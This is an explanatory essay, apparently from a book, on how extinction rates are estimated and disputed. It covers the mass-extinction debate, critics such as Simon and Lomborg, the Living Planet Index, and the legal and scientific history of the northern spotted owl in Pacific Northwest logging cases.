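The estimate of 16 is too low because nobody has checked most of the 80,000 species, and the estimate of 91 is probably too high because extinct species are more likely to be assessed. The highest estimate has the best sampling but extrapolates the furthest, using 20 to 34 snails to represent some 200,000 extinct species of every kind. Many land snails live on a single island or rock outcrop and cannot easily move, whereas many insects, which make up about half of all known species, can fly. On the Red List, 4.6 per cent of adequately assessed molluscs were extinct, but only 0.9 per cent of insects. The true loss is very probably much greater than 882 species, but the snails are weak evidence that it is as high as 150,000. The disagreement is mainly about missing data, so more surveys of insects would narrow it.

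### A peak about a century ago

John Wiens of the University of Arizona and Kristen Saban, now at Harvard, have questioned whether extinction is accelerating. They started from a 2023 study of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians by Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, Soulé's former supervisor. Ceballos and Ehrlich concluded that the loss of whole genera was "rapidly accelerating" and "destroying the conditions that make human life possible".

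In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) extended the search to all plants and animals on the Red List. They found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of the genera IUCN had assessed. Fifty-eight were birds or mammals, and 76 per cent had lived only on islands, although only about a fifth of species are found there. Losses were fastest in the 1870s, the 1890s and the first decade of the 1900s, and have since slowed.

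The two teams disagree partly because they displayed the same kind of record differently. Ceballos and Ehrlich plotted the running total of extinct genera by century, and a running total can never fall. Wiens and Saban counted new losses in each period. Their figures also rise by century, with the most extinctions in the twentieth, and show a slowdown only when they divide the past two centuries into decades.

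In October 2025 Saban and Wiens published a companion study of 912 extinct species. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte 2025), a summary by their university, reports that extinctions of plants, land vertebrates and arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) peaked about 100 years ago. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) adds that nearly two-thirds of the 912 species had lived on islands, where the main cause of extinction was introduced animals such as rats, pigs and goats. Three-quarters of the extinctions on continents were in rivers and lakes.

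The slowdown might be an illusion, because biologists can take decades to declare a species extinct, which leaves the record of recent losses the least complete. Wiens and Saban tested this for genera by adding 37 that IUCN lists as "possibly extinct". Losses among these 37 were fastest in the 1960s, but losses across the combined list still peaked in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They also doubted that listing delays could explain a decline lasting more than 100 years. This is good evidence of a real slowdown in birds and mammals, which biologists watch closely. The evidence is much weaker for insects, because IUCN has assessed at least one species in only 2,532 of 89,311 genera.

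Wiens and Saban offer two explanations for a real slowdown in extinctions. Conservationists have saved some birds and mammals, and many of the most vulnerable island species were already extinct. Neither is a reason to expect low losses in future. Most threatened species today live on continents and are losing their habitat, and extinction debt may be building up there without yet affecting the count. Saban and Wiens also found that past extinctions were a poor guide to which groups are now in danger, which undermines forecasts that project past extinctions forward, whether alarming or reassuring.

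### When is an extinction a mass extinction?

Palaeontologists usually recognise five mass extinctions, the most recent of which killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. A common definition, from a 2011 review in *Nature* by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues, requires the loss of 75 per cent of species in less than two million years. Barnosky's team calculated that if every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, most groups of vertebrates would lose 75 per cent of their species in under 550 years. Pimm told *Popular Science* that it would be a mistake to assume that every threatened species will die out, and pointed to the recovery of some whales.

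In April 2025, Wiens and Saban argued in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* that the present crisis does not meet this definition. Cowie and colleagues had already accepted in 2022 that a 75 per cent loss "has not yet occurred", but thought that the mass extinction "has probably started". They replied to Wiens and Saban in the same journal, and Wiens and Saban answered in August with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*.

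Whether a mass extinction has started depends on future losses. At a steady 100 E/MSY, 75 per cent of species would disappear in about 14,000 years if no new ones evolved, which is fast enough to count as a mass extinction. The preprint *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction* (2026) estimates that this loss would take 2,604 to 34,808 years at current rates. It argues that a mass extinction can be confirmed only afterwards, and that people would fail to recognise one in progress in 49 per cent of the scenarios it explores. One reason is that nobody knows how many species exist, and taxonomists still describe more than 13,000 new animal species a year.

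The two sides' forecasts differ less than their wording does. Wiens expects the world to lose between 12 and 40 per cent of its species over the next century. That is an average of 1,200 to 4,000 E/MSY, at least 12 times Pimm's estimate of the current rate. If the world lost the same share of its remaining species in every later century, the total loss would reach 75 per cent in roughly 270 to 1,100 years, a range that includes Barnosky's 550. Wiens does not predict that losses will continue at this pace, and they might slow once the most vulnerable species are gone.

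The result also depends on when the count begins. The IUCN starts at 1500, which excludes the birds that died out after people first settled the islands of the tropical Pacific. One estimate puts these at more than 2,000 species, although it may be too high. Including them would make the total loss much larger, but would also strengthen the case that bird extinctions have slowed. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, Hatfield, Allen and colleagues start about 130,000 years ago, before people helped to wipe out many of the largest land animals. They conclude that human-caused extinction falls far short of the event that killed the dinosaurs, but has probably exceeded almost every episode since. They doubt that it is useful to divide extinction events into categories when their severity varies continuously.

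In *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos told Science News that the dispute was largely about semantics. Ehrlich thought counting extinct species missed the point, because the world could lose nearly all its insects while a small population of each species survived. He was measuring loss by the number of living things rather than the number of species. Falling populations can harm crops and ecosystems long before any species disappears, but they do not show that extinctions are accelerating, which was the claim Wiens and Saban had tested.

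Researchers also argued about how claims about extinction affect the public. Cowie wrote that playing down a mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen", according to The Spectator Australia (2025). Wiens compared overstating extinction to crying wolf, and Leah Gerber, an ecologist not involved in either team's research, told Science News that overstatement could damage scientists' credibility. Wiens and Saban also supported conservation, and ended their study of genera by saying that all living things have inherent value and that people should prevent every extinction they would otherwise cause.

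## Critics of extinction warnings, and results that did not fit them

Critics of extinction warnings have attacked one number more than any other, the 40,000 species a year that the British environmental scientist Norman Myers put forward in his 1979 book *The Sinking Ark*. The economist Julian Simon quoted the key passage at length in a hostile chapter, *Are Humans Causing Species Holocaust?* Myers began with recorded extinctions, about 75 species between 1600 and 1900 and another 75 since, nearly all of them mammals and birds. In a 1993 column, the environmental writer Donella Meadows explained that Myers knew the usual rate of one extinction a year covered only named species in those two groups, so the real rate had to be much higher. Scientists at a 1974 meeting had guessed 100 a year. Myers thought even that too low, because tropical forests might hold two to five million species and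 much of the forest was likely to disappear by 2000. "Let us suppose", he wrote, that one million species died out in the last quarter of the century:

1,000,000 species / 25 years = 40,000 species a year.

Myers called the million "a far from unlikely prospect" but did not explain in that passage how he arrived at it. According to Meadows, his reasoning started from an assumed total of five to six million species. The 40,000 a year was an average over 25 years, and he expected most of the losses near the end. For his own time he suggested at least one species a day, rising to perhaps one an hour by the late 1980s. Even if one species an hour had died out throughout 1975–1989, that would have been only about 131,000 species, and reaching a million would have required 87,000 a year in the 1990s. Anyone who quoted 40,000 a year as the current rate in 1979 was overstating Myers's guess about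 a hundredfold.

Many people did quote it that way. *Global 2000*, a 1980 report to the US president, included Thomas Lovejoy's forecast that perhaps 20 per cent of all species would be lost by 2000. Simon found that the only published source for Lovejoy's main table was *The Sinking Ark*. Myers later told the online magazine Grist that the 40,000 figure had been a "first-cut assessment", which he advanced "primarily to get the issue of extinction onto scientific and political agendas".

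### Simon's case

Simon's best argument was that the recorded extinction rates, one species every four years and then one a year, could not support a forecast of hundreds of thousands of extinctions. He thought a forecast a hundred times lower was just as believable. To justify the higher one, biologists needed data linking lost forest to lost species. Where people had looked, the losses seemed too small to support it. Puerto Rico lost 99 per cent of its primary forest but only seven of its 60 species of land bird. In Brazil's Atlantic forest, which had shrunk to about a tenth of its original area, zoologists could not properly declare any known animal species extinct.

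The Brazilian example came from a book that, according to Simon, the IUCN had commissioned in response to questions he and others had raised. Its contributors were worried conservation biologists, yet they agreed that known extinction rates were very low. Simon also asked why biologists who said the exact numbers made no difference to policy mentioned any numbers at all. He thought they did so because large numbers frighten people.

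Lovejoy later replied that Puerto Rico's total forest cover had never fallen by close to 99 per cent. This is true, because shaded coffee plantations and young woodland kept it above 10 to 15 per cent. But with that much forest left, the usual species–area formula, with a z of 0.25, still predicts a loss of 38 to 44 per cent of species, whereas the island lost 12 per cent of its land birds.

Lovejoy had a better answer on Brazil, arguing that few biologists were available to notice an extinction there and that many surviving species might be doomed. The IUCN has since listed two songbirds of the Atlantic forest as extinct, the Alagoas foliage-gleaner and the cryptic treehunter. Nobody has seen the treehunter since 2007, and taxonomists did not name it until 2014, so it could not have been on the zoologists' lists. Still, the formula predicts the loss of nearly half of all species, far more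 than two birds.

Simon was wrong to treat modest extinction rates like those of the past as no less likely than Lovejoy's projection. The past rates were for mammals and birds. Simon himself quoted an estimate from the IUCN book that the world would be losing about 2,300 species a year if other species were dying out as readily and there were 30 million of them. That is far below 40,000, but it is not modest. He also claimed that the world had gained about 300 bird species since 1600. Birds do not evolve that fast, so the gain must have come from taxonomists describing or reclassifying them.

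Myers wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that biologists would presume a species extinct if nobody had seen it for decades. He pointed to a four-year search in Peninsular Malaysia that found only 122 of 266 freshwater fish species, all of which were still officially considered extant. His other example was Centinela, a ridge in Ecuador where a botanist had found about 90 plant species that seemed to grow nowhere else, shortly before farmers cleared it. Botanists later found at least 17 of them in other places, and Myers asked about the remaining 73. In 2024 a team led by Dawson White reported that nearly all the supposedly unique plants grow elsewhere, which means Myers's rule would have classed dozens of living species as extinct.

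### Lomborg's 0.7 per cent

The Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg criticized extinction warnings in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) as part of a broader attack on environmental pessimism. His chapter *Biodiversity* (2001) traced the figure of 40,000 extinctions a year from Myers through *Global 2000* to Al Gore's *Earth in the Balance*. It also cited a 1981 estimate by Paul Ehrlich of 250,000 extinctions a year, with half of all species gone by 2000. According to Spiked's *Extinct arguments* (2001), after Lomborg asked Greenpeace for evidence, it removed from its website a claim that half the world's species were likely to disappear within 75 years.

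In a reply to his critics, Lomborg (2002) accepted that people were causing extinctions at about 1,500 times the natural rate, and estimated that the world might lose 0.7 per cent of its species over the next 50 years. He mainly argued that governments need to know how big a problem is before deciding how much to spend on it, because the same money could provide clean water or prevent disease. John Rennie, the editor of *Scientific American*, answered that small percentages can also mislead, giving the example of AIDS, which killed three million people in 2001 but only 0.05 per cent of humanity.

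E. O. Wilson, also writing in Grist, called Lomborg's work a "scam" and his estimate an order of magnitude below the most conservative expert figures. Wilson's own estimate was about 0.1 per cent a year. Converting these figures to extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY) allows a comparison with later work:

| Estimate | E/MSY | Species lost in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lomborg, forecast from 2001 | 140 | 0.7% |
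| Wilson, rate at the time | 1,000 | 5% |
| Pimm's team, rate in 2014 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Wiens, forecast from 2025 | 1,200–4,000 | 6–20% |

Lomborg's estimate was slightly higher than the current rate that Stuart Pimm's team calculated 13 years later. Lomborg and Wilson gave similar multiples of the natural rate, 1,500 and 1,000, but Wilson assumed a natural rate about ten times as high. However, Lomborg was making a forecast. Wilson expected the rate to rise as habitats shrank, and some of his calculations included species already committed to extinction. Even John Wiens, who thinks extinctions have slowed, expects much larger losses this century than Lomborg did. Lomborg's figure was a reasonable estimate of the current rate but is probably too low as a prediction.

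In January 2002 *Scientific American* devoted 11 pages to four specialists' criticisms of Lomborg's book. Rennie introduced them in *Misleading Math about the Earth*, under the slogan "Science defends itself". Lovejoy, who reviewed the biodiversity chapter, correctly raised the problem of extinction debt. He admitted there was "some justification" for objecting to Myers's figure of 40,000, since Myers had not said how he arrived at it, but thought Myers deserved credit for being the first to say that the number was large. He also accused Lomborg of ignoring the seven bird species lost in Puerto Rico, which Lomborg had reported.

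Lovejoy did not mention his own forecast that 15 to 20 per cent of species would disappear between 1980 and 2000. When Lomborg brought it up, Rennie asked why he would "resurrect" a claim from 23 years earlier. The forecast period had just ended, which was a good reason to revisit it. At the rate Pimm's team estimated, the world would have lost about 0.2 per cent of its species in those 20 years, and at Wilson's rate about 2 per cent. Lovejoy's forecast was at least seven times too high. The critics were right on this point, and the biologists would have been more convincing if they had said so.

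### The Danish ruling

A dozen scientists, including Wilson, asked Cambridge University Press to give up the book. Pimm and his colleague Jeffrey Harvey filed one of three complaints with the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, an official body that investigates research misconduct. The committees' *Decision regarding complaints against Bjorn Lomborg* found that the book, if judged as science, was "objectively speaking" dishonest because its choice of data was systematically one-sided. But the committees did not find that Lomborg had misled readers deliberately or through gross negligence, partly because he had no special expertise in the subjects he covered. They therefore cleared him of dishonesty in the full legal sense but ruled that he had violated good scientific practice.

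The committees' reasoning was weak. Their members could not agree on whether the book was science at all. They considered appointing independent experts but decided that new ones would add little, and relied mainly on the articles in *Scientific American*. Pimm and Harvey had based much of their complaint on those articles, so the committees were using the accusation as expert evidence. The committees also said it was not their job to decide who was right, but it is hard to show that someone's selection of data distorts the truth without deciding what the truth is.

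In December 2003 the Danish science ministry overturned the ruling. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004), the ministry found that the committees had no mandate to rule on good scientific practice, had not documented their finding adequately, and had published it before Lomborg could comment. The committees dropped the case in March 2004. Reason's *Case Against Scientifically Honest Bjorn Lomborg Dismissed* (2004) treated this as a vindication, but the ministry had not assessed the book's scientific merit, and neither decision showed whether 0.7 per cent was a good estimate.

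### Plots that did not lose species

Simon and Lomborg were outsiders whom biologists could easily see as opponents, but Mark Vellend was an ecologist. In 2013 he and his colleagues analysed more than 16,000 plots around the world in which botanists had counted plants at least twice. They found no general tendency for the number of species per plot to fall, which was an unwelcome result. The next year Maria Dornelas and colleagues reported much the same from 100 sets of repeated counts on land and at sea, although the mix of species in those places had changed markedly.

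These results were compatible with a global loss of species. Suppose two meadows each have ten plant species, with none in common. Each loses three and gains the same four weeds. Both meadows now have 11 species, but their combined total has fallen from 20 to 18. But the findings did challenge a popular argument for conservation. Experiments had shown that small plots with more plant species tend to function better, for example by producing more growth, and conservationists had cited this as a practical reason to stop biodiversity loss. That argument is weaker if most small plots are not losing species.

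*Science advocacy and keeping to the dominant disciplinary narrative* (2017) reports that a *Nature* reviewer worried about press coverage of Vellend's paper, while admitting that its authors had been "careful to state" that they meant local diversity. The reviewer was therefore worried about other people's mistakes. A reviewer can fairly ask for a clearer abstract, but the risk that journalists will misreport a finding does not make it less sound.

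Andrew Gonzalez and colleagues published a more serious critique in 2016. They showed that the plots did not represent where species live or where people do the most damage, and that longer studies were more likely to show losses. They also objected to counting recovery as a gain. If logging reduces the number of plant species in a forest from 40 to 20 and it recovers to 30, a study that starts after the logging will record a 50% increase, even though the forest still has a quarter fewer species than before. Vellend's team answered that such uncertainties affect every large ecological study, and that their critics had only speculated about what better data would show. The critics had good reason to doubt that the result held worldwide, but they had not shown that local diversity was falling.

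Another objection was that a simple species count can hide the loss of native species, as in Lackey's example of the lake. The editorial *Biodiversity gains?* in *Biological Conservation* raised this objection, according to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food systems. The review *Is local biodiversity declining or not?* recommends tracking native and non-native species separately. This is good advice, but it applies equally to studies that use species counts to show a decline.

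Later European studies support parts of both sides' case. A study of 141 areas, described by the German biodiversity centre iDiv (2021), found fewer plant species per site in forests and grasslands but more on mountain summits. *Habitat-specific trends in taxonomic, functional, and phylogenetic diversity in European plant communities* covers about a century and reports that the number of species per plot rose by an average of 0.2 per cent a year. Both threatened and non-native species became more numerous, and the researchers rejected their hypothesis that diversity would be stable or falling. *Local-scale increase masks landscape-scale loss of species richness in managed Pannonian grasslands* reports a rise from 18.3 to 21 species per plot in Austrian grasslands between 2013 and 2024. The plots also became more alike, as in the example of the two meadows, with the average overlap between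 any two rising from 21 to 29 per cent.

Vellend's result was treated more fairly than the *Nature* review suggests. Journals published the paper, the criticism and the replies, and researchers kept testing the result. Some of the dispute was about values rather than data. Vellend wanted to keep values out of measuring biodiversity as far as possible. In a letter to *American Scientist*, Jaime Dickerson agreed, but added that replacing a unique community of plants with widespread invaders is a loss even if the number of species stays the same.

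### The Living Planet Index

Journalists have repeatedly made the kind of mistake the reviewer feared, but theirs made the losses sound worse. The Living Planet Index, produced by WWF and the Zoological Society of London, tracks the size of vertebrate populations. The 2024 edition reported an average fall of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020, based on almost 35,000 populations of 5,495 species. Many headlines wrongly described this as a loss of 73 per cent of the world's wildlife.

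The Living Planet Index averages proportional changes, so a small population can count as much as a huge one. Suppose a lake has 100 otters and 10,000 ducks, and the otters fall to 10 while the ducks hold steady. The index takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, 0.1 and 1, which is about 0.32. It therefore shows a fall of 68 per cent, although the lake has lost less than 1 per cent of its animals and none of its species. WWF and the Zoological Society of London explain the difference, but a single dramatic percentage is easy to misread as the share of animals or species lost.

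A few collapsing populations can also dominate a geometric mean. If one population in ten falls by 99 per cent and the other nine do not change, the index drops by 37 per cent. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues reported in *Nature* that fewer than 3 per cent of the populations accounted for the index's overall decline, then more than 50 per cent. Without them, the average trend was upward. The collapsing populations may be the ones most in need of help, but "average decline" poorly describes what happened to most populations.

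In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Anna Toszogyova, Jan Smyčka and David Storch examined each step in the calculation of the Living Planet Index to find out why it fell so steeply when other studies of the same counts had found that increases and decreases roughly balanced. They concluded that several mathematical problems made the index exaggerate declines. They did not conclude that vertebrates were doing well, and they called for better measures. More accurate arithmetic would not correct a different problem that Lomborg had raised in 2001, that biologists often monitor species because they are already in trouble.

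### "Extinction denial"

In 2020 Alexander Lees and three colleagues published *Biodiversity scientists must fight the creeping rise of extinction denial* in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*. They described three kinds of denial. Some people claim that extinction is mainly a problem of the past. Others accept that it is happening but expect economic growth to solve it. A third group believes that technology and targeted conservation will be enough without deeper changes to society. Lees and his colleagues wanted scientists to challenge such claims in public, as climate scientists had done with claims about global warming.

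They had a real problem in mind, because an accurate fact, such as the small number of recorded extinctions, can support a false conclusion if nobody mentions how few species have been assessed. But "denial" implies that a person refuses to accept evidence, and the categories also cover disagreements that evidence has not settled. Lomborg's expectation that richer countries would regrow their forests is a forecast, which may turn out wrong without being denial. The claim that extinction is mostly in the past is close to a finding by Saban and Wiens, who expect heavy losses in future but found that recorded extinctions peaked about a century ago. A young researcher with a similar result could reasonably worry about being called a denier.

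There is little sign so far that the label has kept sound criticism out of print. *Nature* published Leung's paper in the same year, and the critique by Toszogyova and colleagues followed in 2024. Studies that researchers decide not to submit are harder to count. Simon would have been an obvious target for the label in the 1980s. He made serious mistakes, but he was right about the 40,000 figure, and if his account is correct, questions from him and other sceptics led the IUCN to ask its own experts how many extinctions they could document.

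## The northern spotted owl in science, court and politics

In the late 1980s, environmental groups asked federal judges to stop logging in most of the remaining old forest of the Pacific Northwest. Their case relied largely on biologists' evidence about one bird, the northern spotted owl, and the timber industry paid lawyers and rival scientists to find weak points in the case.

The two fullest legal histories take opposite sides. In *Beyond the Spotted Owl Problem*, Flournoy (1993) defended protecting the owl and blamed the crisis on decades of excessive logging. In *Scientists, Judges, and Spotted Owls*, Swedlow (2003) accused judges of treating disputed models as established facts.

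### The owl and its forest

Spotted owls nest in the cavities and broken tops of large trees. They hunt flying squirrels and woodrats, which thrive among dead trees and fallen logs. Forests with these features and several layers of canopy are usually old. A pair of owls ranges over 3,000 to 5,000 acres of such forest. By 1990 loggers had felled somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent of the region's old growth, and scientists thought 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of owls were left. Two federal agencies, the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, controlled about 85 per cent of the remaining old growth in the western part of the region.

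Eric Forsman, a graduate student at Oregon State University, did most of the early research. He was an advocate almost from the start, writing to officials, testifying at hearings and arguing in his local newspaper. In 1978 the agencies in Oregon accepted guidelines based on his master's thesis and agreed to protect 300 acres of old forest for each of 400 pairs. Forsman then found that the owls used much more land, and an official task force raised the figure to 1,000 acres.

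Forest Service biologists, influenced by the new field of conservation biology, later argued that preserving the owl's genetic diversity required 500 pairs. The number resembles the 500 in the 50/500 rule, but that rule concerns effective population size, which is usually 10 to 20 per cent of the actual population. The effective size of 500 pairs, or 1,000 birds, would be only 100 to 200.

### The laws

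Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service lists a species as endangered or threatened if causes such as habitat destruction, overuse or disease put it in sufficient danger (Congressional Research Service, *The Legal Framework of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)*). The agency must decide on biological grounds alone. Once a species is listed, federal agencies must ensure that nothing they do, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise it or damage its designated *critical habitat* (Congressional Research Service, *Endangered Species Act (ESA) Section 7 Consultation*, 2023). They generally have to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service first. Consultation rarely stops a project. Flournoy cites a count for 1986 in which nearly 11,000 consultations led to 52 findings of jeopardy and blocked two projects.

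The National Forest Management Act gave the owl's defenders a second legal tool. Its 1982 regulations required the Forest Service to manage habitat so as "to maintain viable populations" of native vertebrates and keep them well distributed. *Managing Multiple Uses on National Forests, 1905-1995* credits the 1982 revision with strengthening the viability requirement, although the Reagan administration wrote it and some observers suspected the administration of trying to weaken environmental policy. A third law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required agencies to study the effects of their plans and to update the study when significant new information appeared.

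The Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, a law firm for environmental groups, preferred to sue under the second and third laws. Its staff feared that Congress would weaken the Endangered Species Act if protecting the owl stopped too much logging. They also expected judges to defer to the Fish and Wildlife Service on wildlife, but less readily to agencies that sold timber.

### Lande's two models

Both sides needed to know whether the owls were declining. Biologists describe this with the *population growth rate*, λ, which is the number of animals in one year divided by the number the year before. If λ stays the same, a population that starts with N₀ animals will have

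Nₜ = N₀λᵗ

after t years. A population with a λ of 1 is stable. At λ = 0.95 it shrinks by 5 per cent a year, which sounds mild, but only 36 per cent of the animals remain after 20 years.

Nobody could count every owl, so biologists calculated λ from survival and breeding. The best-known calculation came from Russell Lande, a theoretical biologist at the University of Chicago, in *Demographic models of the northern spotted owl* (1988). In Lande's model females start breeding at the age of three, and

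λ³ − sλ² = B,

where s is the share of adults that survive each year and B is the yearly number of daughters per female that live to breeding age. Lande's estimates of 0.942 for s and about 0.018 for B give a λ of 0.96. The margin of error was wide enough that the population might have been stable.

The result depends heavily on how long adults live. An annual survival rate of 0.942 means adults live about 17 more years on average, whereas other modellers had assumed about 10. Using 10 years would lower the survival rate to 0.90 and λ to 0.92, doubling the annual loss. Increasing the number of surviving daughters by a tenth would raise λ by only 0.002. Yet Lande based his estimate of adult survival on just 69 spotted owls and comparisons with other birds, and his figure for young adults on seven owls.

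Lande's second model asked how much old forest the owls needed. Some good territories are always empty, because owls die and young ones may not find the vacancy. In the model, these empty territories make up a constant share of the whole landscape. Lande took old forest to cover 38 per cent of the national forests in Oregon and Washington, and owls to occupy 44 per cent of it. The empty part was therefore 56 per cent of 38 per cent, or about 21 per cent of the landscape. As loggers cut the forest, the occupied part shrinks but the empty part does not:

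| Old forest, as share of landscape | Occupied by owls, as share of landscape | Share of old forest occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 17% | 44% |
| 30% | 9% | 29% |
| 25% | 4% | 15% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% |

The owls would die out even if a fifth of the landscape remained suitable for them, and the Forest Service planned to log until less than that was left. The agency proposed protecting only the territories that owls were using, which would not be enough to save them.

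This was an important insight, but the figure of 21 per cent depended heavily on its assumptions. If owls occupied 60 per cent of the old forest, the threshold would be 15 per cent. The calculation also assumed that the population was in balance with its habitat and that only forest more than 200 years old was suitable.

Lande's paper originated with Andy Stahl, an analyst for the Legal Defense Fund, who was looking for a scientist to write a paper that showed logging hurt owls and that a judge could understand. Lande knew nothing about spotted owls when Stahl found him, and sketched a first model on a napkin. Stahl obtained favourable reviews of a draft and released it at a press conference in 1985. By the time a journal published the paper, Lande had adopted the longer lifespan and greatly reduced his estimate of the decline. These changes were unhelpful to his sponsors and count against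 the impression that the science was made to order. His warning about habitat still stood because it came from the second model.

### The refusal to list

GreenWorld, a group with about 20 active members, petitioned for the owl's listing before the larger organisations were ready. The Fish and Wildlife Service rejected GreenWorld's first attempt, which did not contain the word "petition", but accepted a second in 1987. The Legal Defense Fund hurriedly filed its own petition on behalf of 28 groups, relying on Lande's work. On 17 December 1987 the agency refused to list the owl, citing a lack of data on population trends.

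Judge Thomas Zilly ruled on 17 November 1988 that the refusal was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard a judge decides only whether the agency has rationally explained its decision, not whether an owl is in danger. The agency's own specialist in population viability, Mark Shaffer, had concluded that continued logging would probably lead to extinction. Three outside experts had reviewed Shaffer's analysis and agreed with its conclusion, though all had some criticisms. One of them, Michael Soulé, acknowledged problems with the data and models but could not see how "a responsible biologist" could conclude anything else.

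The agency had also cited Mark Boyce, a zoologist at the University of Wyoming, as finding a low risk of extinction. Boyce wrote to say he had not. Swedlow objects that Boyce actually thought the data were too poor to support any conclusion, which matched the agency's stated reason for refusing. That is a fair criticism of Zilly, who said little about this overlap.

The agency's stated reason was incomplete. In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that managers had removed a section of the scientific review warning that logging would lead to extinction, and had replaced a 29-page appendix of supporting opinions with a report by a timber industry consultant. The regional director admitted that he had refused the listing partly because he expected his superiors to reject any other decision. The clearest documented distortion of evidence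 in this case came from managers who did not want to act on it, rather than from the mission-driven scientists who worried critics of conservation biology.

The Fish and Wildlife Service reversed itself in April 1989 and formally listed the owl as threatened in June 1990.

### The industry's experts

Boyce testified for a timber group in a 1989 hearing before Judge Helen Frye in Oregon. Lande and Gordon Orians, a zoologist at the University of Washington, appeared for the environmentalists. Orians had said that breaking up old forest made it harder for owls to replace their losses, because more young died and owls searched longer for territories. Boyce replied that modellers had assumed these effects rather than observed them, and that nobody had reliable evidence of a decline.

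Some scientists on the environmental side had conceded much of this. In 1986 a panel recruited for the National Audubon Society pointed out that projecting the steepest estimated declines back only four generations implied an absurd 38 million pairs of owls. It said no data showed whether milder estimates like Lande's were right. The panel still recommended protecting at least 1,500 pairs, as a hedge against its own ignorance. Boyce and the panel largely agreed about the evidence. The panel differed from the Fish and Wildlife Service on inductive risk, in this case whether ignorance was a reason to wait or to protect more forest.

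Industry scientists also questioned whether the owls needed old growth. Larry Irwin, whom an industry research council hired in 1986, thought earlier researchers had sampled too narrowly by working from roads on federal land. He and his colleagues surveyed a wider range of forests and found owls living in younger ones. Government and university biologists answered that these birds were refugees from logged areas and would not last. Only years of fieldwork could settle the point, and the industry had started late. The industry also had two years to respond to Lande's draft before anyone used it in a lawsuit, but produced neither a rival model nor a critique.

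Frye declined to choose between the experts and eventually ruled that the Bureau of Land Management had to study the new information whichever of them was right. Such victories show that the biologists' evidence was too serious for an agency to ignore, not that it was correct.

### Jack Ward Thomas's committee

In October 1989 four federal agencies agreed to appoint a committee to devise a "scientifically credible" plan for the owl. Its chairman, the Forest Service biologist Jack Ward Thomas, had no previous connection with the owl, but most of the other members did, including Forsman. The committee let industry and environmental groups watch its meetings, and industry scientists gave several presentations.

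The members treated their case as a set of hypotheses that evidence might refute. One of them, Barry Noon, later described the method with the biologist Dennis Murphy in *Ecological Applications* (1992). The members began with three statements that would have made a plan unnecessary: that the owl population was not declining, that owls had no preference for forests of a particular age or structure, and that the forests they preferred were not shrinking. They drew up reserves only after rejecting all three, then tested the reserves' size and spacing against field data, ecological theory and computer models.

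The evidence against the three statements varied in quality. Almost every study showed owls concentrating in old forest, which had shrunk from about 17.5 million acres in 1800 to 7.1 million. The population data were weaker. Two studies that the committee trusted gave annual declines of 5.3 and 14.1 per cent, and a third that it did not trust gave 2.5 per cent. The committee warned against using any of these rates to predict future numbers or reconstruct past ones.

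In its 1990 report, the committee called the existing policy of protecting single pairs "a prescription for the extinction of spotted owls" in much of their range. It proposed large reserves instead, most of them big enough for at least 20 pairs and no more than 12 miles apart. An isolated pair may die without being replaced, but in a cluster of 20 a young owl can take over a neighbour's empty territory. In the committee's simulations, clusters of 15 or more pairs appeared stable. For further evidence it had to rely on other bird species, on islands off Britain and California. It set the 12-mile spacing by consensus and acknowledged that it knew of no objective way to choose a distance.

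Loggers could work between the reserves if they left enough cover for young owls to cross. Half of each nine-square-mile block had to have trees that averaged at least 11 inches in diameter and shaded 40 per cent of the ground.

The committee also made concessions that helped the industry's case. It found no relation between forest fragmentation and how far young owls travelled or how long they survived, which supported Boyce's complaint about the models. It accepted that a forest's structure mattered more than its age, and that suitable habitat could develop within 80 to 120 years of clear-cutting. Its members disagreed about whether foresters could deliberately create such habitat, so they recommended protecting old forest until someone had shown it could be done.

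The plan was a compromise that set aside 7.7 million acres, including about three million that loggers could otherwise have used. The committee expected the number of owls to fall by 40 to 50 per cent over the next century before stabilising, and Thomas told members of Congress there was no room left to bargain. Biology could suggest how many owls a given network of reserves would support, but accepting the loss of up to half of them was a policy choice. The committee said so fairly plainly, explaining that a strategy ignoring human needs would fail.

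### Injunctions and exemptions

The Forest Service promised to act "not inconsistently" with Thomas's plan but did not adopt it. On 23 May 1991 Judge William Dwyer barred the agency from selling timber in owl habitat until it had a plan that satisfied the viability rule. Newspapers expected the order to delay about 80 per cent of timber sales in the national forests of Washington and Oregon.

Forsman, by then a Forest Service biologist, had testified that political pressure on earlier plans had produced "an absolute minimum" with little chance of success. Dwyer found "a deliberate and systematic refusal" to obey the wildlife laws and blamed senior officials in the executive branch. Swedlow, a critic of the litigation, agrees that judges found agency biologists very persuasive when they testified that their agencies were doing too little. Because the biologists were criticizing their own employers,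 they were hard to dismiss as hired experts.

The administration of George H. W. Bush then took the unusual step of seeking exemptions from the Endangered Species Committee, which Congress had created in 1978 to exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" because it can allow a species to die out. According to Fortune (2025), an exemption must be the only way to achieve net economic benefits in the regional or national interest. The Bureau of Land Management requested exemptions for 44 timber sales, and in May 1992 the committee approved 13 by five votes to two.

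The exemptions achieved little. According to BuildingGreen's *Logging and the Spotted Owl* (1992), two injunctions still blocked the sales that July, and Stahl said that evidence from federal agencies opposed to the exemptions had helped the environmentalists in court. The Ninth Circuit ordered a hearing in *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Oregon Lands Coalition* (1993) into whether the White House had communicated privately with committee members about the case.

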